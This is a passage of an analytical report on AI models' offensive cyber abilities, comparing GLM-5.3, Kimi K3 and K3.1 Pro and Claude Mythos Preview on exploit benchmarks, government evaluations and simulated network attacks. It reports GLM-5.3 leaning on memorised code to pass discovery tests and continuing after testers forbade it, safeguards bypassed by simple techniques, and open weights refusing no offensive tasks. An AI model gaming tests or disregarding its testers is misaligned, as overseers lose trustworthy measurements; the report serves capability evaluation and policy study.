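### What the three cyber benchmarks measure

CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, so the task is closer to reproducing a bug report than to searching a program for unknown flaws, though Z.ai and most news reports treat it as a test of vulnerability discovery. The Italian firm noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) makes this objection and cites the CyberGym paper's finding that people sorting through 759 raw crashes confirmed only nine zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers), or about one for every 84 crashes.

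ExploitBench tests what an attacker could do with 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. It groups its 16 milestones into five tiers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026). The lowest tiers cover reaching and triggering the flaw. To move up from the third tier to the second, the model must escape a sandbox that walls off part of the engine's memory. The top tier includes running any code the attacker chooses, which in a browser is like taking control of a whole tab. Programs check every milestone, and they repeat the checks for the higher ones under different memory layouts so that a lucky guess doesn't pass.

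ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. The model receives the source code and an input that demonstrates the flaw. It must then gain unauthorised control of a target and retrieve a hidden code, with no partial credit. A second model also judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. Claude Mythos Preview retrieved the code on 226 tasks in two hours but used the intended flaw on only 157 of them. The standard version switches off some of the target's defences.

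### Whether cyber skill rose more than the rest

The scores in the table come from the model card. Raw percentages are hard to compare across tests of different difficulty, so the table shows gains and gaps as points on CAISI's ability scale. These points are rounded to the nearest ten and are rough because some tests give partial credit. "Best closed" is the highest score among the closed American models in Z.ai's comparison: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In place of Fable 5, the cyber tests use Mythos 5, a version without cyber safeguards that only vetted organisations can use.

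| Test | Field | GLM-5.2 (%) | GLM-5.3 (%) | Gain (points) | Best closed (%) | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Cyber | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80 | 83.8 | −10 |
| ExploitBench | Cyber | 24.4 | 54.4 | 230 | 78.0 | 190 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Cyber | 3.3 | 12.1 | 240 | 24.9 | 150 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Coding | 4.6 | 28.3 | 370 | 34.6 | 50 |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 46.2 | 66.9 | 150 | 72.7 | 50 |
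| ProgramBench | Coding | 9.5 | 19.0 | 140 | 33.0 | 130 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100 | 88.8 | 10 |
| NL2Repo | Coding | 48.9 | 58.0 | 60 | 69.7 | 90 |
| AutomationBench | Agentic work | 26.2 | 48.2 | 170 | 46.2 | −10 |
| Toolathlon | Agentic work | 59.9 | 73.0 | 100 | 76.2 | 30 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Agentic work | 23.8 | 28.5 | 40 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Reasoning | 54.7 | 62.5 | 60 | 64.5 | 10 |

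The median gain on the nine general tests was about 100 points, and exploit development improved by more than twice that. Only Terminal-Bench 3.0, a hard test of command-line work, showed a larger gain. GLM-5.2 completed 29 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, and GLM-5.3 completed 105.

GLM-5.3 gained less on CyberGym than on most of the general tests, even though Z.ai set out to train vulnerability discovery. Saturation probably explains part of this. It is unknown how many of CyberGym's tasks are solvable, but if only 88% were, the same scores would mean a gain of about 210 points instead of 80. GLM-5.3 solved about 11 more of the 1,507 tasks than Mythos 5, a difference well within chance, so the two models are tied.

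But GLM-5.3 also remained furthest behind in exploit development. It trailed the best closed model by 150 to 190 points on the exploit benchmarks, compared with 50 or less on most of the general tests. Its exploit skills had improved faster than its other skills, but GLM-5.2 had trailed by about 400 points on both exploit benchmarks.

GLM-5.3's general knowledge hardly changed, as one would expect with an unchanged base model. It scored 91.7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4%. GLM-5.3 rose seven points to 60 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

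Other organisations confirmed the coding gains. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. GLM-5.3 also had the highest rating of any model in Z.ai's comparison on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that Artificial Analysis ran itself. Cyber skill therefore rose as part of a broad improvement in agentic work. Working through a long technical task, testing ideas and recovering from failures help with both ordinary programming and writing exploits, so some of the cyber gain would probably have come without any cyber training.

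General ability alone doesn't explain GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 tied with GLM-5.3 on the Intelligence Index but scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench.

### How Z.ai's test settings affect the scores

Z.ai ran CyberGym with no time limit, at the model's highest reasoning effort, and placed the agent inside the same container as the vulnerable program. It also removed the code's version history and blocked most websites to prevent cheating. If rival developers got their scores under tighter limits, the comparison favours GLM-5.3, and a lead of less than one percentage point could easily disappear.

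On ExploitGym, Z.ai took the unusual step of converting each model's running time using its published output speed, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, two hours of continuous output is 828,000 tokens for GLM-5.3 and 288,000 for Kimi K3. A faster model does help an attacker in a hurry, but speed also depends on the hardware, so anyone who runs the weights privately will get a different speed. DeepLearning.AI lists GLM-5.3 at 90 tokens per second, which would cut its two-hour allowance by more than a fifth.

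Even with more time, GLM-5.3 trails the closed models. It completed 130 tasks in six hours, while in two hours Mythos 5 completed 181 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 216. Z.ai used 869 of the benchmark's 898 tasks and does not specify whether its totals include attacks that used an unintended flaw.

For ExploitBench, Z.ai ran each task three times and credited the model with every milestone it reached in any run. This gives a higher score than a single run would, but the effect seems to have been modest, because other testers got similar results.

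### Outside checks

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a separate body from Britain's AISI, ran ExploitBench on both GLM models and published the results on 30 October, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The table shows the institute's scores alongside those of Z.ai and CAISI, as percentages of the 16 milestones.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
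|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4 | 54.4 | 40.0 |
| CAISI | 21.4 | about 61 | 38.1 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21.0 | 52.1 | 32.6 |

CAISI took the best of three tries at each task and the Japanese institute allowed only one, so their figures are not directly comparable. But all three testers found that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score and scored higher than Opus 4.8. CAISI's tests also support Z.ai's result for a competitor, Kimi K3. CAISI measured it at 32%, almost exactly Z.ai's figure.

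The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that submits an exploit for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning between steps, and GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. On 2 October, the institute had reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit skill had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. A regulator relying on the first GLM-5.3 run would have kept that conclusion and wrongly ranked GLM-5.3 as safer than GLM-5.2.

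GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight of the 41 tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. On seven of those eight, it could run arbitrary code. It reached at least the third tier on 31 tasks, so its average reflects partial progress on many flaws more than complete attacks. The 41 attempts cost an estimated $679 in total, or about $17 each.

These results don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into a real browser. The institute tested V8 on its own, without Chrome's other protections. The flaws and their fixes were also public, so the model may have seen some of the solutions in training.

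CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. It had put GLM-5.2's cyber lag at 4.3 months. By CAISI's estimates, Z.ai's extra training kept the lag roughly steady while the frontier jumped in April. Epoch AI's later estimate, from Barry, was six to seven months.

Neither figure shows whether GLM-5.3's cyber skill came early. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall lag at 6.1 months, and if GLM-5.3's is the same, its cyber skill again came about two months early. But the new post-training also raised general ability, so the overall lag may be shorter. If it is less than four months, the cyber skill came late.

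GLM-5.3 came closest to the frontier in Anthropic's tests, where it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Chance could easily explain the difference between these rates, 12% and 14%. Other results show a wider gap. Mythos Preview solved 157 ExploitGym tasks in two hours when Anthropic ran it, compared with 105 for GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's tests, though the two companies counted time differently.

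Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's much cheaper ones, and it benefits if customers or legislators see open weights as reckless. Near-parity between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview also supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the latter. The results from CAISI and the Japanese institute make a large jump in exploit skill credible even without Anthropic's evidence, but they don't establish that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

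The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 simulated scenarios that drew on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. In the three scenarios it completed, GLM-5.3 moved from one compromised application into internal services and coordinated work on several machines. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3. As with GLM-5.2 on AISI's ranges, open-weight models seem to have become able to carry out sustained attacks later than they became able to complete short exploit tasks.

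Irregular also gives a reason to doubt the parity in discovery. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by looking for what has changed, but this would not help it find a flaw that was in the original. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code after the testers forbade it. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code as well, so the problem casts doubt on discovery scores in general.

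Z.ai also says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Flaws found in live code are better evidence that a model can discover vulnerabilities than CyberGym results are. But without a count for GLM-5.2 or a closed model given the same code and budget, they don't show how much GLM-5.3 improved or whether it matches the frontier.

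### The two-week delay and the case for open access

Z.ai held the weights back for about two weeks after the announcement to complete security assessments and strengthen safeguards, and gave early access to selected security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

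Z.ai also promised to screen risky requests, monitor the model's work, train it to refuse malicious tasks, and limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Those controls can work on Z.ai's own service, but the screening and monitoring don't carry over to copies of the weights that people run themselves, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after publication. When Irregular tested the published weights, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. The model's page on the hosting platform Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made from it, though the number of downloads is not the number of users.

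Z.ai argued for publishing the model because defenders outside large companies also need these tools. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme for Mythos, left out most open-source maintainers and small security teams. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," Z.ai wrote. It started an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to the model.

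A real incident supports this. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's test agents, because safeguards had stopped American models from helping.

GLM-5.3's mix of skills gives the argument some further support. The model scored level with the frontier at finding and fixing flaws, which is mainly what maintainers need, but trailed at writing working exploits, which attackers also need. Defenders' advantage is weakest just after a fix comes out, because the patch reveals the flaw and many users have not yet installed it. Turning a patch into an exploit is also the task on which GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score. Small teams that are slow to update stay exposed longest, and they are the defenders Z.ai wanted to help.

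Z.ai's two-week delay also added little to the preparation window, the time defenders have between a skill appearing in a restricted model and appearing in an open one. Most of the window in this case came from the months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably speed up attacks considerably.

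By 6 October, more than a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, considers this a point against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that the harm was not immediate. But attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no records with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model they used. A month is also little time for attackers to build a new tool into an operation.

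## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: a strong general model with weaker hacking skill

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The two models tied on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. A regulator who judged K3 by its general ability would have overestimated its hacking skill. Moonshot then removed hacking material from the training of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. Even so, K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to match the best closed models of June 2026 on AISI's newest simulated networks.

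### How close K3 was overall

K3 scored only three points below Claude Opus 5 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis also rated it 1682 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, according to Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3*. That put K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 (1588) and behind GPT-5.6 Sol (1730) and Fable 5 (1743).

Some commentators went further and declared that the American lead was gone. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, objected that Axios had based this claim on a single benchmark, Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that K3 was also well behind in mathematics. K3 was therefore near the frontier on many general tests, but not all.

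The table compares K3 with the best closed American model on Z.ai's card and gives the gaps in points on CAISI's ability scale. Z.ai itself ran K3 on ExploitGym but doesn't say where most of the other scores came from.

| Test | Field | Kimi K3 (%) | Best closed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding | 88.3 | 88.8 | 10 |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 67.5 | 72.7 | 40 |
| Toolathlon | Agentic work | 76.5 | 76.2 | 0 |
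| AutomationBench | Agentic work | 46.7 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Agentic work | 27.6 | 28.6 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Reasoning | 59.8 | 64.5 | 30 |
| CyberGym | Cyber | 80.0 | 83.8 | 40 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Cyber | 8.1 | 33.7 | 310 |
| ExploitBench | Cyber | 32.2 | 78.0 | 350 |

K3 trailed by 40 points or less on every general test here and by more than 300 on both exploit tests. Its gap on CyberGym was no larger than on the general tests, so its weakness was in exploit development rather than in security generally.

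K3's slowness explains part of the ExploitGym gap. K3 could use about as many tokens in six hours as GLM-5.3 could in two, according to Z.ai's conversion of running time to tokens. With those nearly equal token limits, K3 completed 70 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 105.

### The joint British and American evaluation

A week after K3's release, AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way it hosted the model allowed only a few tests. The American models again ran without system-level safeguards, and K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

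*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The gap was largest at the most dangerous milestone, running any code the attacker chooses, which the American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks and K3 reached on none. With so few tasks, K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%. UK AISI and CAISI estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so their estimate has a wide confidence interval and would be too low if K3 were better at other kinds of hacking.

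The second test was "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 had further to go than it appears from these averages.

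K3 completed the attack on the network in one of ten attempts, while two closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, but it shows that K3 can carry out the whole attack without human help. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone gave it initial access to the network.

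K3's lag in months was less unusual than its scores, because frontier scores had jumped in April. In AISI's earlier tests on the same network, February's Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while April's Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times in ten. K3's results fall between theirs, which puts it three to five months behind the frontier. That is at the short end of the four-to-seven-month lag AISI had estimated for open-weight models earlier in July.

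K3's cyber skill was late only relative to its general ability. If K3 roughly matched closed models from May or June overall, its general lag was one or two months, and the difference in lag was between −1 and −4 months, where a negative number means that cyber skill lagged more than general ability. This estimate is rough because AISI and CAISI did not measure K3's general ability, but it has the opposite sign to CAISI's +1.8 months for GLM-5.2.

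### Why K3 was weaker at exploits

One explanation for K3's uneven skills is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation would fit this pattern, because Anthropic's filters block exploit work and the copied outputs would therefore contain little of it.

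K3's weakness in mathematics counts against this explanation, because those filters don't block mathematics. An earlier Moonshot model also had a similar profile before Fable existed. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from late 2025, against OpenAI's GPT-5. K2 Thinking scored 89.3% to GPT-5's 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, 56.2% to 63.0% on the software test SWE-bench Verified, and 40.0% to 73.5% on the hacking test Cybench. On an Elo scale, K2 Thinking trailed by about 10, 50 and 250 points. Fable's filters can't have caused the large gap in hacking, though filters on some older model might have contributed.

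A simpler explanation is that Moonshot put less effort into exploit development than its American rivals, and less than Z.ai later put into security for GLM-5.3. That would also explain why GLM-5.3 did much better on ExploitBench.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro on 23 October and its weights on 4 November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, between GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index also placed it above GPT-6 Astra.

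Hacking skill rose as Moonshot scaled up post-training. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot attributes part of that skill to security-related content in the mid-training data, which is selected material used between general pretraining and post-training. It attributes the rest to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

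Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test of exploit development. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The software's defences are switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) adds in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

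The test is probably very small, since all four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18). If there were 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the data was removed, which could easily be chance. The true effect of removing the data could be anything from a slight gain to a loss of about 30 percentage points. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 between K3 and K3.1 Pro is too large to dismiss as chance.

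Allowing three attempts also makes the effect look smaller. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 90.5% success rate within three attempts would mean about 54% per attempt, and 81.0% would mean about 42%. That difference would matter more to an attacker who has only one chance, because a failed exploit would crash the target and alert its owner, than to one who can keep trying.

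Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard doesn't account for the safeguards on closed models such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. An attacker whom those safeguards would block gains a great deal from an equally skilled open-weight model, even if that model doesn't extend the frontier.

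Marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what available tools already allow, is a better standard. K3.1 Pro may have added little risk in exploit development, since V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher on Moonshot's own test, but it added more in long network attacks.

### K3.1 Pro on AISI's new ranges

AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than "The Last Ones". AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the overall finding, and Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the details below. Both models used the same scaffold and standard hacking tools. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran K3.1 Pro as released.

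| Range | What the model faces | K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | Finished 3 of 10; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no password; one vulnerable website is exposed, and the machines are patched | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
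| Zero Energy | No planted route in, and a security review found no known one | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so AISI did not need to modify or trick it. A successful run cost about $42, but an attacker would also pay for failed runs. If those cost the same as successful ones, the total cost per success would be about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version.

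AISI ran 10 to 12 attempts per range, so it can't rule out modest differences between the models. The networks had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and no cloud services. AISI also did not test exploit development, so K3.1 Pro could still trail Mythos 5 at writing exploits, as K3 had trailed frontier models.

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI judges that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July. Open models are now much more skilled when they arrive, because they have reproduced the jump that frontier models made in the spring. The lag would be longer if an older closed model, such as Mythos Preview, could match K3.1 Pro on the new ranges.

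For K3.1 Pro, unlike K3, there are separate estimates of overall and cyber lag. Raschka's figure for its overall lag when the weights came out was about two months. Counted to the same date, its lag on AISI's ranges was about five months:

difference in lag = 2 − 5 = −3

K3.1 Pro's skill in network attacks therefore lagged its general ability by about three months, though different testers measured the two lags and public tests may overstate its general ability. Results on the Zero Energy range are a more concrete sign of this weakness. GPT-6 Astra ranked below K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, but it solved the range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

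### Whether hacking skill can be separated from coding skill

K3.1 Pro solved far more exploit tasks than K3 even though Moonshot had removed security material from its training. Maier concludes that offensive skill emerges from general training data and that removing security data has a limited effect. If so, developers can't make a first-rate programming agent without also making a capable hacker, and a follower's hacking skill should rise with its coding skill.

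A small gain in general reliability could plausibly produce a jump in exploit skill like the one from K3 to K3.1 Pro, with no new knowledge of hacking, because a working exploit takes many dependent steps. If it takes 20, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole chain 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it completes the chain 82% of the time. This would also explain how exploit skill could increase so much while K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's long coding test rose only from 56% to 61%.

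But K3 is evidence that general ability isn't enough. It nearly matched the best closed models on several coding and agentic tests, yet never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench. General ability could still explain this result if K3 fell just short of the reliability that long exploits require. It is less able to explain GLM-5.3's much higher exploit score after extra security training.

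Moonshot's removal may also have been incomplete. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, and neither Maier nor AsiaOne reports that Moonshot filtered K3's pretraining data and retrained from scratch. K3.1 Pro could have kept security knowledge from pretraining and learned to use it better through general practice. Filters also miss relevant text, especially ordinary discussions of code that never mention an attack.

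Another possibility is that the model learned the skill from ordinary debugging data. Tracing a crash to a memory error involves much of the same work as exploiting that error. A filter for security material would leave these debugging examples in the data, and removing them too would probably make the model worse at programming.

A developer could separate these explanations by training several copies of a smaller model from scratch, changing one thing at a time, and testing each on private sets of exploit and coding tasks. The explanations predict different results:

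| If the skill comes mainly from | A stricter filter for security material | Removing debugging data about crashes and memory errors | More practice on long tasks unrelated to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security data the filter missed | Exploit score falls sharply | Little change | Little change |
| Ordinary debugging data | Little change | Exploit score falls, and some coding skill with it | Little change |
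| General agent ability | Little change | Little change | Exploit score rises |

The explanations can all be partly true, and the sizes of the changes would then indicate how much each contributes. The developer would also need a copy trained with an equal amount of randomly chosen coding data removed, since losing any data could lower the scores. The test set would need several hundred tasks, because 21 are too few to reliably detect a change of ten percentage points.

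A test that needs less compute can start from the published weights. Researchers could give K3.1 Pro a small amount of exploit training and do the same with a model that has similar coding skill but never saw security material at any stage. If K3.1 Pro improved much faster, it had probably kept knowledge that the filter was meant to remove. An attacker with the weights could then also teach it to write exploits with less training.

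## Claude Mythos Preview: how soon others could do the same

Moonshot tried to weaken its model's hacking skill before publishing the model. Anthropic left the skill in Claude Mythos Preview and limited who could use it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, so the restriction could only give defenders some extra time.

### The restricted release and the months after it

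Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about 50 organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The first members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

The technical case for the restriction came from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Mythos Preview also produced working exploits 181 times from flaws that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript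 engine, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Cheng and colleagues later wrote that this ability to build complete attacks had worried them more than the ability to find flaws.

Carlini and colleagues also said they had not trained the model specifically for this work. They attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they were right, rivals would acquire the same skill just by continuing to improve their general models.

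On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. According to mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Within days, a US government order limited foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, days after the order, so foreign developers who had lost Fable 5 could download a strong alternative almost at once. The order covered two American products and did not apply to a Chinese model with open weights. GLM-5.2 was still far behind at building exploits, but GLM-5.3 followed in late August. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the defenders' head start was over.

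### How long the head start lasted

The head start began on 7 April and ended when people outside Anthropic's control could get an equivalent model. The end date depends on which ability is used to judge equivalence.

| Ability to match | First known match | Available from | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising one of Mythos Preview's best-known finds when shown the faulty function | gpt-oss (open weights) | August 2025 | None |
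| Finding vulnerabilities in targeted tests | GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 16 June 2026 | 2.3 months |
| Cyber benchmark scores, counting closed models | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | By 23 June 2026 | At most 2.5 months |
| Building exploits in Anthropic's own tests | GLM-5.3 (open weights) | About 28 August 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Carrying out a whole attack on a simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights) | 4 November 2026 | At most 6.9 months |

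Exploit building is the most relevant ability for measuring the head start, because it was Anthropic's main reason for the restriction. By that measure, the head start was a little under five months, based on Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3 still trailed on the ExploitGym benchmark, so on that test the head start had not ended in August.

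The claim of parity in June, which SecureWorld's *Alert* made for targeted vulnerability detection, is weaker because those tests were already close to saturation.

GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). This ended Anthropic's technical lead but didn't give everyone the capability, because OpenAI requires organisations to register before using its most capable hacking models.

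The last row is an upper limit because AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In July, Kimi K3 had already come fairly close to Mythos Preview on an older range.

Many defenders had less time than the table implies. An organisation that joined Glasswing on 2 June had under three months before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, and the small teams that Anthropic never admitted had no head start.

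### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws.

The count of 10,000 relies partly on the model's own severity ratings. In April, professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports, agreeing exactly with its rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. That is a good record, but Carlini and colleagues note that Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the model's ratings of the rest may be less reliable.

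Far fewer flaws had reached the people who could fix them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, cites Anthropic's count of 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed across 281 open-source projects by the same day. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* reports 97 deployed patches. If those patches were all for the 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities, maintainers had fixed about 6% of them. Dividing 97 by 10,000 would be misleading because the 10,000 includes flaws that partners found in their own software and could fix privately.

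Mozilla used the time unusually well. It released about 14 months' worth of Firefox security fixes in 30 days, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that several of the flaws were sandbox escapes, which let an attacker who already controls one walled-off part of the browser reach the rest. Fuzzing, the standard method of testing a program with huge numbers of random inputs, rarely finds them. An attacker needs a sandbox escape to turn most browser flaws into a complete break-in, so fixing several makes many other attacks harder.

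### Whether small models could already find the same flaws

Within two days of the announcement, people were publicly arguing over whether Mythos Preview had done anything that cheap models couldn't. The security firm AISLE had tested the flaws Anthropic used as showcases. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Fort, extracted the faulty function from each program, added some context and asked small models to assess it in a single reply, without tools.

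The easier case was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, that gave an attacker complete control of a machine. All eight models recognised it. The smallest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The harder case was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Understanding it required working out how a calculation goes wrong when numbers grow too large. Only gpt-oss-120b recovered the whole explanation, though Kimi K2 recovered much of it. Qwen3 32B assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but assessed the OpenBSD code as robust.

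Fort concluded that cyber skill is "jagged", with no model best at everything. Another of his tests used a harmless piece of code that resembles a well-known type of flaw. Several small open models gave the right answer, while larger closed ones raised a false alarm. He first ran that test in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 has since passed it.

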